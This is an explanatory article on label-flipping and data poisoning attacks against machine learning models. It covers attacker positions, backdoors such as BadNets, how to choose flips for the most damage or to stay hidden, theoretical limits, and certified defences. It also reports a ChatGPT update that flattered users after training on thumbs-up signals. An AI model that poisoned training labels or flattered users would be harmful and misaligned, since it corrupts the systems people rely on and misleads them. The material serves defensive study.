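# Manipulation of data labelling in machine learning and its effect on models

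## How training labels are made and where an attacker can change them

Label manipulation is the deliberate corruption of the answers a machine learning model learns from. It is a form of data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), to give the field a common vocabulary. It dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Attacks on spam filters came two years later, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and language models.

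Attacks on labels matter because most classifiers are trained to match their labels. Someone collects examples and labels each one, such as "spam" for an email, "malware" for a file, or "reply A is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs agree with the labels as closely as possible. A loss function measures the disagreement, and training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the sum of loss(f(x; θ), y) over all examples, where x is the example, f(x; θ) is the model's output and y is the label.

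The formula has no separate term for the truth, so the model learns to reproduce whatever label is used as y, even if it is wrong. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how strongly a wrong label can affect training. The model outputs a probability p that an email is spam, and each training example shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to y − p, where y is 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail. Suppose the model already gives a spam message a probability of 0.9. With the correct label, y − p is 0.1, and the example shifts the parameters slightly in the right direction. If the label is flipped, y − p is −0.9, and the shift is nine times as large in the opposite direction. A few flipped labels among thousands of correct ones usually have little effect. The harm depends on how many labels are flipped and which examples they belong to, and both depend on who was able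 to change the labels.

### The routes by which labels arrive

The oldest way to get labels is to pay people to write them. OpenAI's projects for improving its models can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some of them read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Annotators can interfere more directly than anyone else because they write the labels. One rater who had worked for several AI companies described two habits to Cox: choosing at random without paying attention, and choosing the worst output on purpose to sabotage the training.

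Those two habits affect the data differently. A rater who picks at random between two replies is right about half the time, and the mistakes favour no particular kind of reply. These mistakes are random label errors, meaning wrong labels that nobody chose in order to do harm. The saboteur's labels are wrong whenever the saboteur can tell which reply is better, and they all push the model the same way. The rater doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. This is one anonymous person's account, and it includes no measurements of any model.

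Between the annotator and the developer there is often a labelling company, which recruits the workers, checks their output and delivers the labels. The developer has to trust those checks. Futurism, drawing on documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, described a programme that the labelling company Scale AI ran for Google, in which contributors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-written text during 2023 and 2024, and in many cases still got paid. The contributors seem to have wanted money for little work, rather than to harm Google's models. Control of a labelling company can also change. OpenAI cut its ties with Scale days after Meta, a rival of OpenAI, invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder, as Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*. Metz did not report any tampering, but whoever controls a labelling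 company could in principle alter any label it delivers.

User feedback costs the developer far less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. Developers don't interview the people who click, and one person may hold several accounts. Recommender systems have the same weakness. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) reviews attacks in which fake users submit product ratings that the attacker has computed to do the most damage. How many labels an attacker can afford to submit this way depends largely on the price of each additional convincing account.

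Other labels come from software, such as an antivirus engine, a set of rules or a language model, which can label millions of items that no human will ever look at. Here the attacker is often the author of the item. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit files to a threat intelligence platform (a service that collects suspicious files), and antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. They treat this as a case in which the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. That is true as long as the software labels files correctly, but an author who can predict its mistakes can write a file that it will mislabel, and so get a false label into the training set without changing any labels directly.

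A teacher model produces outputs that serve as training labels for another model, the student. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", and when an existing model writes them, the new model is trained to reproduce any errors they contain. Anyone who can tamper with the teacher or its inputs can influence the student's labels. Developers do not always know that they are using a teacher. The contractors in Cox's report lost their jobs for handing in AI-generated work, so some of the labels OpenAI was paying people for came from a chatbot.

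However they are made, labels end up in a file or a database. An intruder with write access to it can change any label, even after everyone involved in the labelling has worked honestly, whereas an annotator can change only the labels of items assigned to them. Vassilev and colleagues list ordinary computer security measures as remedies: access controls, and records that prove where the data came from and that nobody has altered it since.

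### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy until the model is of little use. Goldblum and colleagues call such attacks "untargeted", and other authors call them "indiscriminate". A targeted attack changes the output on chosen inputs or on one class, while the rest stays normal. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a signal chosen by the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first backdoor poisoning attack to the BadNets experiment of 2017. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Unlike the other two kinds of attack, a backdoor also requires somebody to place the trigger in the input once the model is in use.

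*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, also distinguishes attacks by the kind of error the attacker wants. Some attackers need one particular wrong answer, such as a fraudster who needs the model to output "approve", while others accept any wrong answer.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the settings used to train it. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because a defence has to withstand the worst case. An attacker without it can train a substitute model on similar data, design an attack on the substitute and hope it also works on the real model. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, most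 black-box poisoning attacks have worked this way.

The flip budget is the number or share of training labels that the attacker can change. It depends mostly on the attacker's position. If ten thousand contractors shared a job equally, each would control 0.01% of the labels, while an intruder in the database might control all of them and limit the changes only to avoid detection. Flipping labels requires no access to the model, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that an availability attack by this method may require a large percentage of the data. Attackers who can calculate which changes will do the most damage should need fewer, though the calculation may require white-box access.

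*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies poisoning attacks by whether the attacker alters only the labels, only the inputs, or both. A label flip, strictly defined, changes the label of a training example and leaves the example itself untouched. The NIST glossary uses this definition, but the main text of the NIST document also counts the insertion of new examples with false labels as label flipping.

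Attacks that change only the inputs are called clean-label attacks, because every label remains correct. Goldblum and colleagues describe one such attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam stuffed with words from legitimate email. The victim's system correctly labels these messages as spam, and the filter learns to distrust the legitimate words, so it later blocks real mail. Attackers have since tried to poison Gmail's filter as well. In most backdoor attacks, the attacker both adds a trigger to the input and changes the label, although label-only backdoors also exist. A defender who reads an example with a flipped label carefully can see that the label is wrong, but one who checks only the labels will find nothing to correct in a clean-label example.

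### How to tell whether an attack has worked

Experiments on poisoning mostly report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on untampered test data. Attack success rate is the share of the inputs targeted by the attacker on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. An availability attack succeeds if it lowers clean accuracy. A good targeted attack or backdoor has a high success rate but keeps clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model, so a developer who watches only accuracy will miss it.

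Measuring clean accuracy also requires test labels that the attacker could not change. If the test set comes from the same corrupted store as the training set, a model that has learned the false labels will score well on them. Something close to this happened in OpenAI's update, with no attacker involved. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its results had generally looked good in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just added the same sort of signal to the training. OpenAI thinks this added signal probably amplified the problem, along with several other changes made at the same time.

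### A worked example with ten loan applicants

A lender has ten past applicants with incomes of 1 to 10 units, and the true rule is to approve everyone with an income of 6 or more. The learning algorithm receives only the ten incomes, each labelled "approve" or "deny", and picks the cut-off that makes the fewest errors on them. With correct labels, it picks 6 and makes no errors.

Suppose an attacker who can flip two labels changes those of applicants 6 and 7 to "deny". Everyone up to 7 is now labelled "deny" and everyone from 8 upwards "approve", so the learner adopts a cut-off of 8. This fits every label, so the training error doesn't reveal the attack. If the attacker flips applicants 2 and 9 instead, no cut-off fits all ten labels. A cut-off of 6 gets two wrong and every other cut-off gets at least three wrong, so the learner stays at 6. Flipping 7 and 8 does more damage than either.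 A cut-off of 9 then gets only applicant 6's label wrong, while the true cut-off of 6 gets two wrong, so the learner adopts 9 and denies loans to three good applicants.

| Labels flipped | Cut-off learned | Training errors left | Clean accuracy on the ten applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 and 9 | 6 | 2 | 100% |
| 6 and 7 | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| 7 and 8 | 9 | 1 | 70% |

The budget is the same in the last three rows. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would relabel applicants 6 and 7, while one who wants to do the most harm would relabel 7 and 8. If the aim was to have applicants 6 and 7 refused, the attack success rate is 100% in both cases. In a real population where only 2% of applicants had those two incomes, the cut-off of 8 would still leave clean accuracy at 98%.

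A careless clerk who mislabels two applicants at random is much less dangerous than an attacker. Of the 45 possible pairs, only four are certain to move the cut-off by two places or more. Mislabelling 6 and 7 or 7 and 8 raises it, and mislabelling 4 and 5 or 3 and 4 lowers it. The clerk picks one of these pairs about 9% of the time, while an attacker who knows the data and how the learner works can do so every time. It is easy to try all 45 pairs, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip ten labels out of a thousand. That is far too many to test one by one, so attackers on real datasets have to rely on approximations and rules of thumb.

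## What can be proved about the harm corrupted labels can do

In the loan example, a clerk who mislabelled two applicants at random usually did little damage, but an attacker who chose which two to mislabel could do a lot. Computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can achieve with limited data and computing time, shows that this difference holds generally. Some of its results apply to every possible learning algorithm.

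Most of these results use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this framework, as described in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), an unknown rule labels every input "yes" or "no". The learner knows which class the rule belongs to, such as the class of all income cut-offs, but not which member of the class it is. Inputs arrive at random from an unknown source, each with its correct label, and the learner outputs a rule. The error of that rule is the share of future inputs from the same source that it labels wrongly. The learner succeeds if, whatever the source and the true rule, this error is below a chosen level ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule need only be approximately correct because rare inputs may never appear in training,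 and only probably so because the sample may be unlucky.

With clean labels, the learner can discard every rule that contradicts an example. A rule with an error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If the class contains 100 cut-offs, about 150 examples are enough to be 95% certain of discarding every rule with an error above 5%. This method fails once some labels are wrong, because the true rule contradicts those labels and is discarded too.

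### Four models of error

Theorists call wrong examples "noise", whether accidental or deliberate. In every model below, h is the share of training examples that the errors can affect.

Random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced, is the mildest model of label noise. Each label flips with probability h, independently of the other labels and of the input. In adversarial label noise, which is label flipping in the strict sense, an attacker chooses up to a share h of the labels to flip and leaves the inputs unchanged.

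In the malicious error model, which Valiant proposed in 1985, an attacker gets to replace each example with probability h. The attacker can substitute any input and any label but can't choose which examples to replace. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that this attacker has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the internal state of the learner. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) describes a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset and then chooses which examples to rewrite, up to the same share.

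### Why random errors do so little harm

Suppose labels flip at random with probability h, and a rule has true error q. The rule disagrees with a training label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The expected rate of disagreement is therefore q(1 − h) + (1 − q)h, or h + (1 − 2h)q. With h at 20%, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule with a 10% error disagrees with 26%. When h is below one half, a rule with a lower true error always has a lower expected disagreement. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason a learner can still pick the rule that best fits the corrupted labels. When h is one half, every rule is expected to disagree with half the labels, so learning is impossible.

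Randomly flipping a fraction h of the labels shrinks the measured gap between a good rule and a bad one to 1 − 2h times its original size, so the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2h)². That is 25 times as many when 40% of labels are flipped and 100 times as many at 45%.

A single wrong label can make some algorithms fail. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes one that learns lists of conditions. Applied to loans, it would start with every possible condition for approval and strike out any that an approved applicant fails to meet. If one applicant is wrongly labelled "approve", the algorithm can strike out a condition that the true rule needs, and it never restores it. The chapter's remedy is to act only on frequencies measured over many examples. Suppose each label is flipped with probability h, and flipping an example's label always changes whether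 it has some property. If the property's true frequency is P, its frequency in the corrupted data is h + (1 − 2h)P. The learner can subtract h and divide by 1 − 2h to recover P.

Diochnos also considers an attacker who can choose whether to flip a label, but only on randomly selected examples. This attacker cannot force the learner to collect more data than random errors would. Each kind of input keeps its correct label more than half the time, so the learner can still find the true rule with enough examples. Malicious intent therefore adds little harm unless the attacker can also choose where the errors fall. An attacker who can flip 5% of all labels, and concentrates them on one tenth of the inputs, can make half of the labels there wrong.

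### The limit for malicious examples

Kearns and Li used this idea to prove a limit that applies to every learner. Suppose two rules agree on everyone except one kind of applicant, who makes up a share e of all applicants. Rule A approves these applicants and rule B denies them.

Suppose rule A is true. A share 1 − h of the training examples is honest, so honest examples of these applicants, labelled "approve", make up (1 − h)e of the data. The attacker spends every malicious example on the same kind of applicant, labelled "deny", which adds a share h. The two groups are equal when h = (1 − h)e, or

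h = e/(1 + e).

If rule B is true, the attacker does the reverse and inserts "approve" labels. The learner's data then has the same statistics under both rules, so more data does not help distinguish them. Whichever label the learner gives these applicants, it is wrong about a share e of all inputs under one of the two rules.

For e = 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. Among 1,050 examples, 1,000 would be honest and 50 malicious. About 50 of the honest ones would concern the disputed applicants, so the labels for them would split evenly. No algorithm that gives fixed answers can guarantee an accuracy above 95% at that rate. An attacker with a larger share can produce the same tie by behaving honestly part of the time. The proof requires only that the class of rules contain two that agree on one input and disagree on another. Kearns and Li worked with separate sources of "yes" and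 "no" examples, and Diochnos gives the version for a single stream.

A learner can get fairly close to the limit. Kearns and Li proved that, for any finite class, a rule that disagrees with nearly as few training examples as possible has an error below e if the malicious share is below e/4 and the sample is large enough. The amount of data needed grows quickly as the malicious share approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs at least on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples when the share is Δ below the limit. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is by the size of the largest set of inputs it can label in every possible way. It is 1 for income cut-offs and n + 1 for linear separators, which add up n weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

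Learners that see only one kind of label tolerate much less corruption than learners that see both. For lists of conditions on n yes-or-no attributes, Kearns and Li showed that a learner given only "yes" examples can tolerate a share of malicious examples of less than e/(n − 1), where e is the target error. With 51 attributes and a target error of 5%, that limit is 0.1%. The same bound applies even when the false "yes" examples are ordinary "no" cases mislabelled at random rather than chosen by an adversary.

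A learner can do better by tossing a coon for each disputed applicant, which makes it wrong about only e/2 of all inputs, whichever rule is true. The limit then becomes 2e/(1 + 2e), the form in which Servedio states it, so the learner can still reach a target error of 5% with a malicious share of up to about 9.1%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gave the first algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to this limit with a reasonable amount of data, answering a question other researchers posed in 1999.

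### The limit for label flips

An attacker who can only flip labels cannot add inputs to the region where two rules disagree, but can choose which labels to change. Suppose this region holds a share 2h of all inputs. The attacker flips half of its labels, which uses up the budget of h. Each rule then matches half of the region's labels, whichever rule is true.

On every input in the disputed region, any answer is wrong under one of the two rules. The learner's error under rule A and its error under rule B therefore add up to at least 2h, so one of them is at least h. With 50 flips among 1,000 applicants, the disputed region contains 100 of them, and no algorithm can guarantee an error below 5%.

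A learner that must give fixed answers can do worse. If the whole region is one repeated input, the learner gets all of it right or all of it wrong, and it cannot guarantee an error below 2h. Blanc proved that a learner that can randomize its answers can get arbitrarily close to h. A learner with fixed answers can do almost as well if no single input is common.

| Error model | Who picks the examples | What can change | Best guaranteed error, fixed answers | Best guaranteed error, random answers |
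|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | Label | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Adversarial label noise | Attacker | Label | 2h | h |
| Malicious errors | Chance | Input and label | h/(1 − h) | Half of h/(1 − h) |
| Nasty noise | Attacker | Input and label | 2h | 1.5h |

When h is 5% and the learner may answer at random, an attacker who flips labels can force an error of 5%, while one who inserts malicious examples can force 2.6%. The second attacker can also rewrite inputs, but in these worst cases it is more damaging to be able to choose which examples to corrupt. Each flip replaces a correct label in the disputed region with a wrong one. A malicious example also adds a wrong label there, but the honest example it displaces usually comes from somewhere else.

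Blanc also found a way to reduce the harm from nasty noise. If the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, its best guaranteed error falls from 1.5h to h. It can get this knowledge from a large enough sample of inputs that the attacker could not alter, even if they are unlabelled.

### What efficient algorithms can achieve

All these limits ignore computing time. A learner can come at least within a constant factor of them by finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, but the only sure way to do that may be to try every rule in the class. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible lists of conditions. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in quantities such as the number of attributes.

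Efficient algorithms can handle random label errors almost as well as theory allows. Michael Kearns proved that any efficient algorithm that relies only on estimated frequencies can be adapted to random error rates up to one half. Servedio reports that this covers most known PAC algorithms, including one for linear separators. The best-known exception is parity, where the label records whether a secret subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones. Solving linear equations finds the subset quickly when the labels are correct, but the best algorithm Servedio cites for random errors takes nearly exponential time. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still bases a proof on the assumption that no efficient algorithm exists for parity with random errors.

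Errors chosen by an adversary are much harder to handle. Kearns and Li found a general method that lets any efficient learner tolerate malicious errors in roughly log(s)/s of its examples, where s is the number of examples it needs when the data are clean. The method trains the learner on many separate batches and tests the resulting rules on fresh data. At that error rate, about one batch in s contains no malicious examples, so trying somewhat more than s batches should produce at least one good rule. The tolerable share is on the order of 1% for a learner that needs 1,000 examples and 0.001% for one that needs a million. Servedio writes that improving on this without assumptions about the inputs seems quite challenging.

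Linear separators are easy to learn from correct labels, but *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) reports that learning them becomes computationally intractable under adversarial label noise. It is intractable even under some semi-random noise, where the attacker can only vary the probability of a label flip from input to input, up to a cap below one half. An attacker who cannot increase the amount of data required may therefore still make a good rule computationally impractical to find.

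Efficient methods become possible again if the inputs follow a simple pattern, such as a bell curve in every direction, as *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) notes. Even then, *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) finds strong barriers for some related tasks. The guarantees also no longer hold when real inputs don't fit the pattern. The hardness results rule out only an efficient algorithm that always works, so one could still work on a particular company's data.

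In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two strongest attackers when the learner has to be efficient. If the learner must handle every possible distribution of inputs, the two noise models are nearly equivalent. Any class that is efficiently learnable with malicious noise is also efficiently learnable with nasty noise at the same rate, although the error can rise by about h. Unlike the malicious attacker, the nasty attacker can remove honest examples, but this amounts to changing the distribution of inputs, which such a learner must handle anyway.

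The result reverses when the learner only has to handle one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues constructed classes that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately despite malicious errors, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy with a far smaller share of nasty noise. The ratio between the two shares can be arbitrarily large. In their construction, some of the labels encode a secret key. A malicious attacker can add a label that contradicts a correct one, which shows the learner that part of the key has been tampered with, whereas a nasty attacker replaces the correct label and leaves no contradiction. The classes are artificial, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about two for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs of examples.

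### What average error hides

The bounds describe the worst case, in which the attacker knows the true rule and the inputs contain a region of the right size where two plausible rules differ. A real attacker may have neither advantage, and a real model may lose much less accuracy than the bounds allow.

In another respect, the proofs understate the harm, because they deal with average error, which a targeted attack can leave almost unchanged. Suppose there are 100 kinds of applicant, each making up 0.1% of the data, and the class of rules can treat each kind independently. An attacker who can flip 0.1% of the labels can relabel every example of any one kind. The average error rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the attacker could have chosen any of the 100 kinds, so 10% of all applicants were potential victims.

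*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) proves a general version of this for an attacker who knows which input the model will face and corrupts the training data to make the model get it wrong. If some rule in the class is perfectly correct, the share of inputs on which the attacker can make the best learner fail is proportional to h × d, where h is the attacker's budget and d is the VC dimension. The limits on average error, by contrast, do not grow with d. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that if no rule in the class is perfect, the best achievable excess error is of order √(dh), and only learners that randomize their answers can achieve it. Ignoring constants, a budget of 0.1% and a VC dimension of 100 give 10% in the first case and 32% in the second. Large neural networks have VC dimensions so high that both formulas exceed 100% even for tiny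 budgets, so protecting a single prediction requires a different kind of proof, called a certificate.

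## Guarantees that a prediction survives a given number of flips

A certificate proves that a model's prediction for one input would stay the same if up to r training labels were different, no matter which ones. The largest r for which this holds is the prediction's certified radius. An exact method finds that number, while most methods can only prove a smaller one.

In the loan example, one flip is enough to change applicant 6's prediction to a refusal, so applicant 6 has a radius of 0. Refusing applicant 8 takes two flips and refusing applicant 10 takes three, so their radii are 1 and 2.

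Surviving a known attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a guarantee. Flipping the labels of applicants 2 and 9 left the cut-off at 6, so a tester who tried only that pair might conclude that two flips do no harm. But flipping 6 and 7 would have caused the model to refuse two good applicants. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) counted how many flips their own attack needed to change each prediction of an undefended network. They treated this count only as an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack might need fewer flips.

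The certificate is useful even if a developer does not know whether somebody has already tampered with the labels, because it covers every set of labels within r changes of the current one. If an attacker flipped no more than r labels, the original set is one of the sets covered, and training on it would have given the same prediction.

A prediction's radius is the number of label flips it is guaranteed to survive, but the prediction can still be wrong. For example, a model that approves everyone, whatever its training labels, has an unlimited radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model gets right and whose radius is at least r. This measure assumes that the attacker can choose a different set of up to r flips for each test input.

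### Randomized smoothing

Rosenfeld and colleagues produced the first certificates of this kind for data poisoning. In principle, their method flips each training label at random with probability q, trains a classifier on the result and classifies the input. It repeats this many times and takes the majority answer. Because the labels are already noisy, a few flips by an attacker make too little difference to overturn a large majority.

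Let p be the share of noisy training runs that give the majority answer. The prediction is then safe against

r = log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))]

flips, rounded down. If 99% of the runs agree, the formula certifies 19 flips when q is 40% but none when q is 10%. More noise hides more of the attacker's flips, but it also makes a 99% majority harder to reach. A slower calculation by the same researchers certifies about twice as many flips as this formula.

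Training thousands of classifiers for every prediction would be impractical. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a linear classifier on fixed features, which are numerical descriptions of the inputs learned without the labels under attack. The classifier's output for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. A standard inequality limits the probability that random flips push this sum across the decision threshold. The method needs no random sampling, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

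On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attack using at most 23 flips per target could change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions. The smoothed classifier provably classified 81.3% of the test images correctly under any 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy stayed at 50% up to 175 flips. The protection somewhat lowers accuracy when no labels are flipped. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network.

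### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020) get larger certificates in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by splitting up the labels. Their method sorts the training inputs by content, such as pixel values, and divides them into k groups. It trains a separate model on the labels of each group, and the models vote on every new input. Each example belongs to one group, chosen without regard to its label, so one flip can affect only one model and change at most one vote.

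If the winning class w gets n_w votes, the prediction is safe against

r = ⌊(n_w − max(n_c + t_c)) / 2⌋

flips. The maximum is over all the other classes c, and the brackets mean rounding down. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order, so t_c is 1 if class c comes before the winner and 0 otherwise. The margin is halved because a changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up.

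Suppose 1,000 models cast 700 votes for the winner and 250 for the runner-up. If the winner comes first in the tie-breaking order, the formula certifies (700 − 250)/2 = 225 flips, because 225 flips could tie the two classes at 475 votes each and the winner would still win. If the runner-up comes first, it would win that tie, so the formula certifies only 224.

The formula cannot certify more than k/2 flips, so certifying more flips with it requires more models, each trained on fewer labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each gets 50 labels. The models still work reasonably well because they share features learned from all 50,000 images without using the labels. The last column of the table gives the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%.

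| Models | Average accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

Increasing the number of models from 50 to 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by less than two percentage points and raises the certified number of flips about sixteenfold, to 392, which is still only 0.8% of the labels. If ten thousand contractors had shared the labelling equally, the guarantee would cover sabotage by 78 of them.

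On the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, 3,000 models certified 645 label flips with a clean accuracy of 93.90%. Randomized smoothing had certified fewer than 200 flips on the same dataset, with a clean accuracy below 60%.

Levine and Feizi's most extreme test used the 1s and 7s, with a single label for each model. A clustering algorithm first divided the images into two groups without using any labels. The labels were then needed only to identify which group was the 1s, by majority vote. The method was 95.5% accurate and could withstand flips to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels, or 45.8%. It works only when the classes can be told apart without labels.

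*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) increases the certificates by using each example in several models. Further gains from voting may be small. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as little data as any learner can.

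### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Partition aggregation assumes that a single flip can change each model's vote. This is probably far too pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of labels. A tighter guarantee requires working out how training would respond to every possible set of flips, which is extremely difficult for an ordinary neural network.

It is easier for an idealised network with infinitely wide layers. The neural tangent kernel assigns a number Q to each pair of inputs, which measures how strongly a small training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. With a suitable loss function, training the infinitely wide network is equivalent to training a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, with this kernel. Its prediction for a new input t is the sign of

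Σ αᵢ yᵢ Q(t, i),

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, written as +1 or −1, and αᵢ is a weight set during training.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to build LabelCert, the first exact certificate against poisoning for neural networks. The attacker's problem has two levels, because each choice of labels means training again and getting new weights. LabelCert replaces the training step with the equations that any fully trained support vector machine must satisfy. It then rewrites the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A solver searches for the labels that do the most damage to the prediction. If even those labels leave the prediction unchanged, it is certified; otherwise, a successful attack exists.

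The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so Sabanayagam and colleagues used only 10 or 20 labelled examples per class. In one experiment, networks learned to classify scientific papers from 20 labelled examples and the citations between papers. Certified accuracy against a single flipped label was 79.1% for the most robust design and 22.7% for a network that ignored the citations.

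They also certified whole test sets at once, which is more realistic because an attacker normally has to choose one set of flips for all targets. With four of the 20 labels flipped, no prediction could be certified individually. But for every plotted network that used the citations, more than 40% of the predictions would survive whichever four labels were flipped.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made exact certificates fast enough for CIFAR-10. Its method, ScaLabelCert, caps the weights αᵢ at a value so small that every weight equals it whatever the labels are. The prediction then becomes a weighted vote of the training labels, and the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that most support the prediction.

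Suppose five training examples contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2 to a prediction, for a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. The first flip turns 4 into −4, which lowers the total to 2. The second turns a 3 into −3, which lowers the total to −4 and changes the prediction, so the radius is exactly 1. For some CIFAR-10 images, a single model trained this way had a radius of up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's formula can never certify more than 500 flips with 1,000 models.

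EnsembleCert, from the same paper, applies this to partition aggregation. It calculates how many flips it takes to switch each model's vote to each class, then finds the combination with the fewest total flips that changes the overall result. Suppose ten models choose between two classes, the vote is eight to two, and the winner also wins ties. The ordinary formula certifies three flips. If it takes 30 flips to change the vote of each of the eight models, an attacker needs 120 flips to change the required four votes, so the true radius is 119.

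On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. With 1,000 models, knowing their internals no longer helped, so the ordinary formula also gives 173. The advantage of using few models depends on strong regularisation, which limits the influence of individual labels during training. With weak regularisation, more models gave larger certificates.

The result suggests that robust models don't need to be split into hundreds of parts. Levine and Feizi reached a higher number, 392 compared with 219, with different models and a stricter measure. They counted all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only those classified correctly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe their clean accuracy with very small weights as competitive, although this setting may not be the best for accuracy.

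### How many flips it takes to change a linear classifier

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who knows only that the victim will train a linear classifier. They look for the smallest number of flips that lets some linear classifier fit every label and give one target the attacker's chosen answer. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known efficient algorithm solves every case.

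They therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the target to the training data, all with the attacker's label, and train a classifier. If the classifier assigns the target that label, they count the original examples it gets wrong, because flipping those labels would make it fit the whole dataset. For the lower limit, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results.

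In one case, relabelling two training images was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit on the smallest number of flips needed to change a prediction ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. In 11 of these datasets, the average lower limit was below one flip, so the true number often remains very uncertain.

A high lower limit doesn't guarantee that a model trained in the usual way will withstand that many flips. Gupta and colleagues require a classifier that fits all the altered labels, but real training often leaves some errors. By their definition, refusing loan applicant 8 takes three flips, because applicants 6 and 7 must be relabelled too, but the learner in the example refuses applicant 8 after two. The upper limit can understate the number of flips needed in practice, because training may not find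 a suitable classifier even when one exists. When Gupta and colleagues made the flips for the handwritten digits and retrained, they got the prediction they wanted only 17% of the time.

### What the guarantees assume

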